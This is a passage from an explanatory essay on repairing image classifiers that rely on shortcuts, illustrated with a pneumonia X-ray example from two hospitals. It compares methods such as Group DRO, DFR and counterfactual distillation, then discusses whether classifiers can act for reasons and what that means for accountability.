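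These gains are much smaller than the 40 points that Ross and colleagues recovered. The images were harder, and the methods helped mainly where the shortcut was strong, so the gains in some settings were larger than the averages. All the shortcuts were artificial, and the result may differ for real medical images. Still, the result undermines the assumption that correcting a model's explanation corrects the model to the same degree.

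In one setting with a strong corner square, a combination of the methods made the model rely more on the clothing. The heatmaps shifted further towards the clothing than the model's reliance did, and they became a worse guide to which pixels affected the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it.

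The hospitals therefore shouldn't judge the repair by the same kind of heatmap they used to make it. A clean heatmap would probably reassure their doctors. In a survey of 106 people by Schramowski and colleagues, participants lost trust in an accurate model when its explanations were wrong. Swapping the letters again is a better test, because the model was not trained to pass it.

### The cost and limits of masks

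Someone has to draw the masks. The letter is easy to mask because software can find it, but a radiologist would need a long time to outline the relevant part of every lung. Rieger and colleagues avoided manual work on the skin photographs by using software to mark regions whose colour differed from typical white skin. Such a rule might also mark darker skin as a forbidden patch.

Fewer masks may be enough. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) studied networks that process linked data, such as points and the connections between them, and let the training procedure choose which cases an expert should explain. With explanations for less than 20% of the training data, the networks did only slightly worse than with explanations for all of it.

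The accuracy of the masks appears to matter more than their number. Ghitu and colleagues deliberately spoiled their masks in several ways. Shrinking them did little harm, while enlarging them did the most harm because the enlarged masks also covered legitimate features. For the hospitals, a tight box around the letter would be better than one that also covers the rest of the corner.

A mask can't separate a shortcut from the evidence if both occupy the same pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the colour cast was hard to correct for this reason. In a chest X-ray, the scanner's characteristic noise and any traces of the patient's race lie over the lungs, so a mask that covered them would also hide a shadow that indicates disease. Masks also can't control the direction of a feature's effect. A mask could prevent a model from using asthma, but it couldn't ensure that asthma only ever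 raises the predicted risk.

Even with a perfect mask, the penalty applies only to the masked features. In the experiment with coloured pictures, it succeeded because the network switched from the corner rule to the rule at the top, which happened to be acceptable. The loss does not favour an acceptable replacement over another shortcut. Ghitu and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2023) in which reducing a model's reliance on some shortcuts made it rely more on others, but they argue that this is mainly a failure to identify and mask all the shortcuts.

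That reply fits shortcuts that people can find and outline. It is less convincing for the two hospitals, because Zech and colleagues found signs of which hospital a chest X-ray came from in most regions of the image. A network that can no longer use the letter could recover the same information from almost anywhere on the film, including the lungs. After the repair, the developers should run the model on films from a third hospital and compare its AUC within each hospital with its pooled AUC. If the pooled AUC is still much higher, the model may be using another cue to tell the hospitals apart.

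## Repairing a model without marking features image by image

A mask helps only if somebody can locate the feature on the film that the model should ignore. When nobody can, the developers still know which hospital took each film. Some repair methods need only that information, and others rely on an expert's opinion of altered images. Depending on the method, the user must provide a label for every training image, labels for a few, an expert's time, or little beyond the trained model.

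### Group labels for every film

A *group* here means all the films that share both a diagnosis and a value of the suspect feature. The two hospitals have four:

| Group | Films | Marker rule correct | Shadow rule correct | Weight per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 800 | 100% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Well, hospital A | 200 | 0% | 80% | 2.50 |
| Ill, hospital B | 100 | 0% | 80% | 5.00 |
| Well, hospital B | 900 | 100% | 80% | 0.56 |

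Ordinary training counts every film equally, so the marker rule scores 85%. If the developers instead use the weights in the last column, each group counts for a quarter of the total, and the marker rule's score falls to 50%, the average of 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shadow rule's weighted score and worst-group accuracy are both 80%.

With these weights, ill patients make up half of each hospital's total weight, so recognising the hospital, whether from the letter or from scanner noise, doesn't help a network predict illness. If the letter were only masked, the network could still use the scanner noise.

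The weights also change the probabilities the model learns. The model would give any film with a shadow, from either hospital, an 80% chance of pneumonia. That figure reflects only the evidence on the film, so a doctor would still have to combine it with the local rate of pneumonia.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to do as well as possible in whichever group is currently worst. The method is called *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, and its objective is

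min over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ; θ)

where the sum runs over the *n*_g training films in group *g*, θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ is the loss on one film. The software finds the group with the largest average loss and adjusts the network to reduce it. (In practice it updates on all the groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high.) If the loss simply counts errors, the marker rule's worst group has a loss of 1 and the shadow rule's has 0.2, so training now favours the shadow.

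But a large network can memorise the few training images in a scarce group. The training loss for that group then nearly disappears, although the network still uses the shortcut on new images. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with a much stronger weight penalty or by stopping training early. They tested birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), celebrity faces in which few of the blond people are men (CelebA), and pairs of sentences in which words such as "never" usually go with contradiction (MultiNLI). Worst-group accuracy on new cases was:

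| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, usual settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Models trained with Group DRO and early stopping had average accuracy one to four percentage points lower than ordinarily trained models. Early stopping did not help without Group DRO. On Waterbirds, an ordinary model trained with early stopping scored 6.7% in its worst group.

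### Group labels for a few films

Labelling every training image can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a first model's mistakes to find the scarce groups:

1. Train a model briefly in the ordinary way.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on several copies of each of those images and one copy of every other image.

The first model must stop early, because a fully trained network might get every training image right and leave nothing to collect.

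Suppose the first pneumonia model learns the marker rule. Its 300 mistakes are the 200 films of well patients at hospital A and the 100 films of ill patients at hospital B. With six copies of each, hospital A has 800 films of ill patients and 1,200 of well ones, while hospital B has 600 and 900. Both hospitals now have 40% ill patients, so the letter no longer predicts illness. With twenty copies, the letter would predict illness again, but in the opposite direction, because most films from hospital B would then show ill patients.

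The developers therefore need a way to choose the number of copies. Liu and colleagues chose the number that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential. Across four tasks, their method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO.

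*Deep feature reweighting*, or DFR, retrains only the last layer of the network, which combines the features from earlier layers into an answer. Kirichenko proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), on the theory that a network often learns the core feature as well as the shortcut but gives the shortcut too much weight. Developers freeze the earlier layers and fit a logistic regression to their output, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). This takes minutes, and only the small set needs group labels. According to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), DFR's results are similar to those of Group DRO.

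DFR fails if the core feature never reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features selected from all the layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. If the hospitals set aside 20 films from ill patients at hospital B, they can use only 80 films in all.

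Two related methods start by finding a direction in the network's activations that represents the hospital. Developers take films with the same diagnosis from both hospitals and subtract one hospital's average activations in a chosen layer from the other's. P-ClArC then moves every film's activations to the same position along that direction, so later layers can't use it to distinguish the hospitals. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. Both can damage useful features if the direction also partly represents the disease.

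### An expert who judges generated films

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) does not require group labels or a feature that someone already suspects. A *counterfactual* here is an image that software has altered just enough to change the model's answer. For example, if the model classifies a film from hospital A as "ill", an image generator alters the film until the model classifies it as "well". A radiologist then compares the two films.

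If the shadow has gone, the radiologist agrees that the diagnosis should change, and the developers discard the altered film. If the generator has only turned the A into a B, the patient in the picture still has pneumonia, so the developers add the film to the training set with the label "ill" and retrain the model. This gives the model another example of an ill patient with the letter B, the rarest group in the collection.

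In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use *feedback accuracy* to decide when to stop. This is the share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the label should change. They report that CFKD works even when the scarce groups are empty, so that the other methods have no images from those groups to reweight.

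In most of their experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut. A hospital with such a network would hardly need to repair the first one. But human teachers also improved the model in a test on simple artificial pictures. A teacher that answered at random reduced the model to guessing, so adding images alone does not explain the gains.

The quality of the image generator matters as much. On microscope images of breast cancer, the original model had an *average group accuracy* (the mean of the accuracies in the four groups) of 55.3%. CFKD raised it to 78.7% with the researchers' own generator. With three other generators, it was 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, no better than the original model. The gain was smaller for a classifier built on UNI, a foundation model for microscope images. CFKD raised its accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, while DFR reached 73.6%.

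### Pruning responses that acceptable films do not use

Pruning requires the least from the user. Bender and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Linhardt, Müller and Montavon for pruning Clever Hans strategies before anyone has identified them. The user runs some films through the trained network, checks that its explanations for them look acceptable, and then weakens the units that those films do not activate. If none of the films has a letter in the corner, the units that respond only to letters stay inactive, so pruning weakens them.

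All the films at hospitals A and B have letters, so the hospitals would have to obtain films without letters or crop the letters out of their own. Pruning may also remove the model's response to a rare form of pneumonia if the chosen films don't include it. Kauffmann and colleagues already knew that text was the problem when they removed the CLIP features that responded most to it, which made it easier to remove the right features.

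### Comparing the methods when counterexamples are scarce

Researchers had mostly tested Group DRO and DFR with hundreds of images in the smallest group. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five methods under conditions closer to those of a small hospital. They used four sets of images with a planted or strengthened shortcut:

- Squares: artificial pictures in which the model should judge the brightness of a small square but can use the background
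- Smiling: faces with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling people
- Blond: faces in which hair colour goes with gender
- Camelyon17: breast cancer tissue from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts

Each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and each scarce group had 8 images in training and 2 in validation. One version of each dataset had two scarce groups and another had one. The researchers also used the Follicles dataset, which has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, without changing its composition. The model should count the layers of cells in a follicle, but it can use the follicle's size instead.

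They trained one ordinary network on each of the nine datasets and then tried to repair it. The table shows average group accuracy on new images, in percent, when the methods that need group labels had correct ones:

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two scarce groups | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, one | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
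| Smiling, two | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, one | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, two | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, one | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, two | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, one | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

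CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine cases. It had the highest worst-group accuracy in four, and RR-ClArC did in three. On Camelyon17 with one scarce group, CFKD reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. The researchers could not find out why CFKD failed there, partly because only an expert in tissue images can tell whether an altered image is realistic.

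The comparison put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. Kirichenko recommends refitting the last layer on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and used training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of those images correctly, so DFR had almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, by contrast, the balanced set had 93 images per group, the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR improved the network by ten points. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already memorised the scarce images.

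CFKD had an advantage because its teacher was again a network trained on balanced data. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. Most of the 2025 paper's main results reappear in this one, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Some of the DFR results differ considerably, though. On Camelyon17 with two scarce groups, the original network scored 55.3% in both papers, but DFR raised the score to 71.9% in one and 63.2% in the other. Neither paper tested Just Train Twice or pruning.

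### How two validation images can mislead

Every method has *hyperparameters*, settings that developers choose before training, such as the strength of a penalty. For four of the methods, Delzer and Bender chose them by average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a scarce group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, so a long search will probably find settings that look good by luck.

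Validation accuracy did not always identify the best settings for P-ClArC. On the Blond dataset with one scarce group, validation accuracy was highest when the shortcut was removed in layer 1, but accuracy on new images was highest with layer 6. On Follicles, the chosen settings gave 76.6% accuracy, while a different way of calculating the direction would have given 81.1%. Group DRO had only one setting to tune and improved the models more consistently.

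Incorrect group labels made the choice worse. The researchers repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and in one scarce group only 20% of the labels were correct. RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on Smiling with two scarce groups fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. One of the rejected settings would have done about as well as the best model trained with correct labels, but the mislabelled validation images hid this.

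The hospitals are better placed than this because they know where every film came from. They still have few films from ill patients at hospital B, so they should use them carefully. If only a few of those films are available for validation, they should prefer a method with few settings to tune.

### Fairness repairs that did not carry over

A repair may work at the hospital that supplied the data and fail elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested this for race, sex and age. The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using the ordinary method and five alternatives, including Group DRO and DANN. DANN trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and trains the first network to make that guess fail.

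They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a model missed a disease or, when the task was to recognise films without disease, how often it wrongly cleared a patient. The repairs worked on new films from Boston. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

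The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was positive but weak.

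A model trained on Californian X-rays shows how this can happen. In California, it wrongly cleared men and women about equally often. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A gap can therefore open without any change in how the model uses sex, because the new hospital's X-rays are harder for it to read in one group.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to choose a model using only the original hospital's data. On average over 42 settings, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN did best. This is plausible, since a model can't rely on information it has discarded. But the paper's p-value for the comparison of selection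 rules, about 10⁻⁹⁴, is smaller than 42 settings could produce. It probably comes from the 1,000 resamples of those settings and overstates the certainty.

Even in Boston, among models that recognised films without disease, the fairer ones, with smaller gaps in error rates between groups, tended to have larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates. Reweighting the pneumonia films has a similar effect, because it produces the same figure of 80% for two hospitals with different rates.

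### Checking a repair

The final test needs films that played no part in the repair, including in choosing the number of copies, the stopping point or the best of several repaired models. CFKD uses feedback accuracy to select the model, so that accuracy is not an independent check either. The test also needs more films from ill patients at hospital B than the 20 or so in a random test set. Films from a third hospital would show whether the repair carries over to a new hospital.

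The developers also have to check for other shortcuts the model could use instead. Weighting the four groups equally breaks the link between hospital and illness, but illness may still be linked to the use of a portable X-ray machine within each hospital. Splitting each group by whether the X-ray machine was portable makes eight groups, some of which may contain very few images.

Small collections also contain accidental shortcuts. In one version of Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender found a black bar on a few images, all of healthy tissue. In the Blond dataset, SpRAy often sorted the faces by background colour instead of gender. The researchers did not test whether the repaired models used either feature. The hospitals should therefore repeat the whole search on the repaired model, including the grouped heatmaps and edited films, instead of only swapping the letters again.

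Finally, the developers should report the accuracy that they gave up, separately for each group. According to *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review of models that combine several kinds of medical data, most studies give only overall performance, which hides differences between groups. Suppose the repair replaces the marker rule with the shadow rule. If the mix of patients stays the same, the number of errors in the 2,000 films changes as follows:

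| | Marker rule | Shadow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed at hospital A | 0 | 160 |
| Ill patients missed at hospital B | 100 | 20 |
| Well patients flagged at hospital A | 200 | 40 |
| Well patients flagged at hospital B | 0 | 180 |
| Total errors | 300 | 400 |

The repaired model misses 80 more ill patients overall, and the whole increase is at hospital A. Its doctors need to know this before they use the model. A patient there without a shadow still has a 50% chance of pneumonia, so a "not ill" output is not enough reason to send her home.

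## Whether a classifier can act for a reason

If the hospitals replace the marker rule with the shadow rule, they accept 100 more errors on the pooled films. They might defend the choice by saying that the new model gives its correct answers for better reasons. This defense assumes that a classifier can give an answer for a reason, which philosophers dispute. Most of their ideas about this come from thinking about people, who can also do the right thing without a good reason.

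### Credit for doing the right thing

An act has *moral worth* if the person who does it deserves credit for its rightness. In Kant's own version of the shopkeeper example, the man charges fair prices only because this increases his profits, so he deserves no credit. Most philosophers who write about moral worth accept some form of *non-accidentality condition*, under which a person who does the right thing by accident earns no credit for its rightness. They disagree about what makes a right act accidental.

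Singh argues in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality* that the shopkeeper would not deserve credit for acting rightly even if self-interest made him do so with extreme reliability. On this view, the problem with his motive can't be unreliability, although Kant's description of its link to morality as "only very contingent and precarious" suggests that it is. An admirable motive is not enough for credit either. In one of Singh's cases, Dora goes to a concert because she believes the proceeds will go to charity. They won't, but she had promised a friend that she would go and had forgotten the promise. She deserves some credit for her generosity, but none for keeping her word.

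Philosophers give two main accounts of the motive that earns a person credit for acting rightly. On the *right-making features view*, which Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend, the person must act on the features that make the act right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because the money belongs to the customer meets this condition, even if he never thinks about morality as such. On the *rightness itself view*, which Paulina Sliwa and Zoe Johnson King defend, he must give correct change because doing so is right.

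Singh thinks that people with either motive can still do the right thing by accident. Suppose Jack, a surgeon, sees a snake bite a stranger and makes a cut to drain the venom. This is the right thing to do, but Jack does it only because draining venom interests him. Defenders of the right-making features view can answer that draining venom has no moral importance in itself, so it is not the kind of feature they mean. Singh therefore changes the case so that Jack acts only because saving lives interests him. Saving lives is morally important, but Jack doesn't see it that way and doesn't care whether it is. Singh concludes that Jack still deserves no credit for doing the right thing. Singh offers another case for readers who disagree. Anna tells a friend a painful truth because she cares about honesty, and she doesn't care about the friend's feelings. Honesty happens to be right this time,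 but she never weighed it against the pain it would cause.

A person who wants to do what is right can also succeed by luck if he is badly mistaken about what rightness is. Suppose a man believes that the right thing to do is whatever his landlord tells him. If the landlord tells him to return a lost wallet, he returns it because he thinks it right. He does the right thing, but by luck, because the landlord happened to tell him to do something right. On Singh's own view, which combines the two accounts, a person must act on sufficient moral reasons and treat them as moral reasons.

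### From people to classifiers

A closer comparison may be with a belief that is true by luck, since a diagnosis is not usually a moral achievement. Singh notes that Dora's case resembles a well-known puzzle about knowledge, in which someone's justified belief happens to be true for reasons unrelated to its justification.

The pneumonia classifier has no concept of a correct diagnosis, so the correctness of the answer "ill" can't be its reason for giving that answer. The right-making features view is easier to adapt to classifiers, since it doesn't require people to know why the features they act on matter. One could say that a model is right for the right reason if the features that produce its answer also make the answer correct. The shadow rule would meet this condition, but the marker rule wouldn't.

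But Singh's objection also applies to the shadow rule. Like Jack, a model that uses the shadow responds to something important without treating it as important. If the letter had reduced its errors more during training, the model would have used the letter instead. If credit requires some concern for getting the answer right, the model deserves none for using either rule.

### Soldiers, weapons and the right reasons

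Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 against letting autonomous weapons make life-and-death decisions. One of their arguments is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow. Another is that machines cannot act for the right reasons, an objection that would hold even if a weapon chose its targets as well as any soldier.

This argument depends on what it takes to act for a reason. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a person must have something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of the act. Mark Schroeder holds that the consideration must strike her as salient when she thinks about the act. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can do neither. On their view, a weapon that correctly spares a civilian does not spare her for the reason that she is a civilian.

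Purves and colleagues compare the weapon with two soldiers to show why this matters even when nothing goes wrong. One is a racist who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules but cannot appreciate moral reasons. They expect readers to be uneasy about sending either man to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting such men. They also appeal to a tradition in the ethics of war, going back to Augustine, that requires right intentions.

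They do not call for an absolute ban. If autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, that could outweigh the objection, though it would not remove it. They concede that a landmine able to distinguish soldiers from civilians would be a moral improvement in that respect, although it would select its targets without having the right reasons.

The sociopath is the better comparison, because a machine feels no hatred. But he may make us uneasy partly because we suspect he will behave badly once the rules no longer cover his situation, which is a worry about reliability. The argument also can't help the hospitals choose a model, because if machines never act for reasons, a model that uses the shadow rule has no better reasons than one that uses the marker rule.

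### Explaining a network as we explain a person

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explaining automated decisions in terms of beliefs and desires, as we explain human ones. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the flow of electrons or from its program, but treating the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win is far easier. If this predicts the moves well, Dennett sees no further question about whether the computer really has beliefs.

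Zerilli would ascribe to a network whatever beliefs and desires it would make sense to ascribe to a person doing the same job. For a network that assesses prisoners for parole, the beliefs would include the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations learned in training, such as that good behaviour means low risk. The desire would be to assign a risk score, which Zerilli admits is rather trivial. He claims only that something in the network's behaviour can play the role of beliefs in our explanations, not that the network literally has them.

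Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, if it is short and predicts the system's outputs well. We already accept explanations like this from people, whose brains are also too complex to follow step by step. A council that bans tall buildings gives its two or three main considerations, and we don't expect an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. His clearest example is the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the picture. The explanation "snow indicates a wolf, and this picture has snow" is enough to show that the answer was unjustified.

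*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human decisions are not as opaque as algorithmic ones, because people who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards. An explanation that software produces for a network's decision does not change how the network behaves.

Predicting the outputs is also a weak test of an explanation. On the two hospitals' films, "the letter is A" and "the film has hospital A's scanner noise" would predict the marker rule's answers equally well, but only the first describes what the rule responds to. Zerilli discusses a similar explanation, which cites race although the model used age and criminal history. He calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It would be much less valuable to developers trying to repair the model, who might remove the wrong feature. Zerilli also says that a justifying explanation must name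 the factors that actually affected the output. The hospitals would have to edit the films to check which factors those were.

### Explanations for the person who has to decide

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the needs of the person using the system. In their example, a manager, Herbert, thinks that April is one of the three best applicants for a job, but a hiring system leaves her out of its top three. His reasons for choosing her are good but not conclusive. The system may have detected a pattern that he missed, or it may be biased against Black women. Unless he knows why it left her out, he can only settle the disagreement arbitrarily.

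The researchers therefore want the system to give Herbert a *reason explanation*, which would include the main information behind the recommendation and the part each piece played. To make this possible, they use "motivating reason" more loosely for machines, to mean information that plays a certain role in determining the output, without requiring the machine to be aware of it. If the real process is too complicated to describe, they would accept an explanation based on a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations in similar cases.

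They think that Herbert needs to know more than which facts would have changed the result. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and the system would have recommended her without the bribe. The bribe may have counted against her directly, or it may only have cancelled the credit she would otherwise have received for studying at Yale. Herbert might agree with one judgement and reject the other.

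### Graff's objection and the replies

Graff (2025) argues against both proposals in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. He considers the two main families of views about what a reason explanation is. On causal or dispositional views, a reason explanation cites the states that lead someone to act. But a person who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of the act, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to taking something to count in favour of a decision. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows what seemed good about the decision from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the reason seemed a good one, and Graff argues that explanation methods can't provide those answers.

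A person who took snow as a sign of a wolf could explain that wolves live in cold places. For the wolf classifier, the only available explanation is that the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. That explains how the network came to respond to snow, but not why snow would have seemed a good sign to it. Graff concludes that causal explanations are more suitable, and that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily. For instance, a doctor who reads that the model's reason was a shadow might assume that it had considered other causes of shadows.

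In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) is similarly sceptical that automated systems can provide the kind of explanation people want from them. In his dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that current AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein. He allows that systems in limited domains might still respond to the morally relevant features of a situation.

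Zerilli can reply that he never said networks literally have beliefs. That leaves Graff mainly with the objection that the wording misleads users, which experiments could test. Baum and colleagues can reply that their functional sense of "reason" doesn't require the attitude that Graff finds missing. But a reason in that sense is little more than information that influenced the output, so their explanations are hard to distinguish from the causal ones that Graff recommends.

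Some of them have since gone further, claiming that explanations in terms of a system's reasons can be faithful and are "not mere convenient fictions". The claim appears in the abstract of a talk by Eva Schmidt, on joint work with Kevin Baum and Timo Speith, in the programme of Utrecht University's March 2026 workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026). *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, takes the usefulness of AI systems as its starting point: people rely on them because they perform well. Success alone is weak evidence that a system responds to good reasons, because the marker rule outperforms the shadow rule at hospitals A and B. Success that continues when conditions change would be better evidence. Even then, Graff could accept that the model responds to the right features but deny that it takes them to favour anything.

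### A mathematical definition of reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, give the word a formal meaning. They choose a set of cases, such as labelled images, and record how active a given neuron is in each one. This list of activations is the neuron's *reasons vector*. They then treat the activations as evidence about which case is the actual one. Each case *k* starts with a probability, which they multiply by e^(*x*ₖ), where *x*ₖ is the neuron's activation in that case, and they rescale the results to add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition, such as "this patient is ill", is

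strength = ½ log (odds after / odds before)

A positive value means that the neuron supports the proposition, and a negative value means that it counts against it.

Suppose there are eight films, four of them from ill patients, and a neuron whose activation is 1 if a film's letter is A and 0 otherwise. Three of the ill patients' films and one of the healthy patients' films have an A. If all the films are equally probable at first, the odds of illness rise from 1 to (3e + 1) / (e + 3), or about 1.60, so the strength is about 0.24. If two films in each group had an A instead, the strength would be 0, even though the neuron would work in the same way. The strength therefore depends on which films the researchers choose. On the two hospitals' own films, the letter neuron would count as a reason to conclude that the patient is ill.

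The researchers also tested whether changing the neurons picked out by this measure has the expected effect. In a small language model that judged film reviews, changing ten activations at a time reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" verdicts and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones. In a network for handwritten digits, changing 20 neurons nearly always stopped it from recognising the digit. Attempts to make it report a particular digit succeeded less often, about 60% of the time for most digits.

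Finally, they trained a digit network with an added reward for output neurons that strongly support the right label. It withstood adversarial changes better than an ordinary network, with 44.6% accuracy against 27.1% in one test. But the reward depends only on how the neurons compare with the training labels. If a letter predicted those labels, a network could get much of the reward by detecting the letter.

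Hornischer and Leitgeb call for tests on larger models and harder tasks. Their definition does not refute Graff, because a neuron's activity can be evidence to an observer even if the network does not take anything as a reason. The experiments establish that the outputs depend on the neurons the researchers changed.

### What the output depends on

Even if Graff is right that classifiers have no reasons, the hospitals can still ask which features an output depends on, and whether those are the features that make it correct. They can answer both questions without ascribing mental states to the model. On the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, roughly, a feature causes an output if changing that feature alone would change the output. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) draws on this account to classify explanations by the interventions they target.

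Suppose there is a shadow on the film of the patient at hospital A who had pneumonia and later asked how the doctors knew. Her case is one of the 1,700 that the marker rule gets right. The table shows how three models would classify her film before and after editing. The model that combines the letter and the shadow uses the earlier 40% cut-off.

| Film | Marker rule | Shadow rule | Model using both |
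|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited: letter A, shadow | Ill | Ill | Ill (94%) |
| Letter changed to B | Not ill | Ill | Not ill (31%) |
| Shadow removed | Ill | Not ill | Ill (50%) |

All three models classify the unedited film correctly. The edits show that the marker rule's answer depends on the letter, while the shadow rule's answer depends on the shadow. The third model uses both, but only changing the letter reverses its answer.

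The answer "ill" is correct because her lung is infected, and the infection appears on the film as a shadow, so the shadow rule was right because of her infection. The letter shows only which hospital took the film, and the marker rule reports every patient at hospital A as ill. It was right about this patient only because she belonged to a group in which most people were ill. The shadow rule deserves no moral credit for being right, but the hospital can truthfully say that it answered "ill" because of the shadow.

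The letter might also depend on her illness, if her family doctor sent her to hospital A because he already suspected pneumonia. If she had been healthy, she might have gone to hospital B, and the marker rule would have output "not ill", so its correct answer would not be a complete accident. The hospitals could still reject the letter as a ground, because it would only reflect the family doctor's suspicion. Whether a dependence is acceptable therefore also depends on which features the hospitals have recorded as permitted.

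Changing one feature at a time can miss features that a model depends on. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever the film has *either* an A or a shadow would still classify this patient as ill after either edit, and only both edits together would change its output. Testing the features in combination also helps with the difficulty about April's bribe. In the model that uses both features, removing the shadow divides the odds of pneumonia by 16 whichever letter is on the film, and changing the letter from A to B divides them by 36 with or without a shadow. The letter therefore acts as separate evidence of illness and doesn't alter how much the shadow counts.

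## Whether a correct decision on illegitimate grounds is an accountability failure

Suppose hospital A diagnosed its pneumonia patient by the marker rule, and the radiologist passed on the output without reading the film. The antibiotics worked, nobody was harmed, and a doctor who had studied the film would have given the patient the same treatment.

Under the definition used so far, this is an accountability failure, because nobody can truthfully give her an acceptable ground for the diagnosis. But the definition doesn't establish that she has a legitimate complaint. Answerability might require the hospital to tell her the ground on which it decided, or only to give her good reasons for what it did. If good reasons are enough, somebody can read the film now, find the shadow and show it to her. Philosophers disagree about which of these duties an institution has when it relies on a model.

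### The case for judging only the decision

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend the less demanding duty. They argue that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and someone can justify its decisions. Justifying a decision means giving normative reasons for it, which need not be the reasons that produced it.

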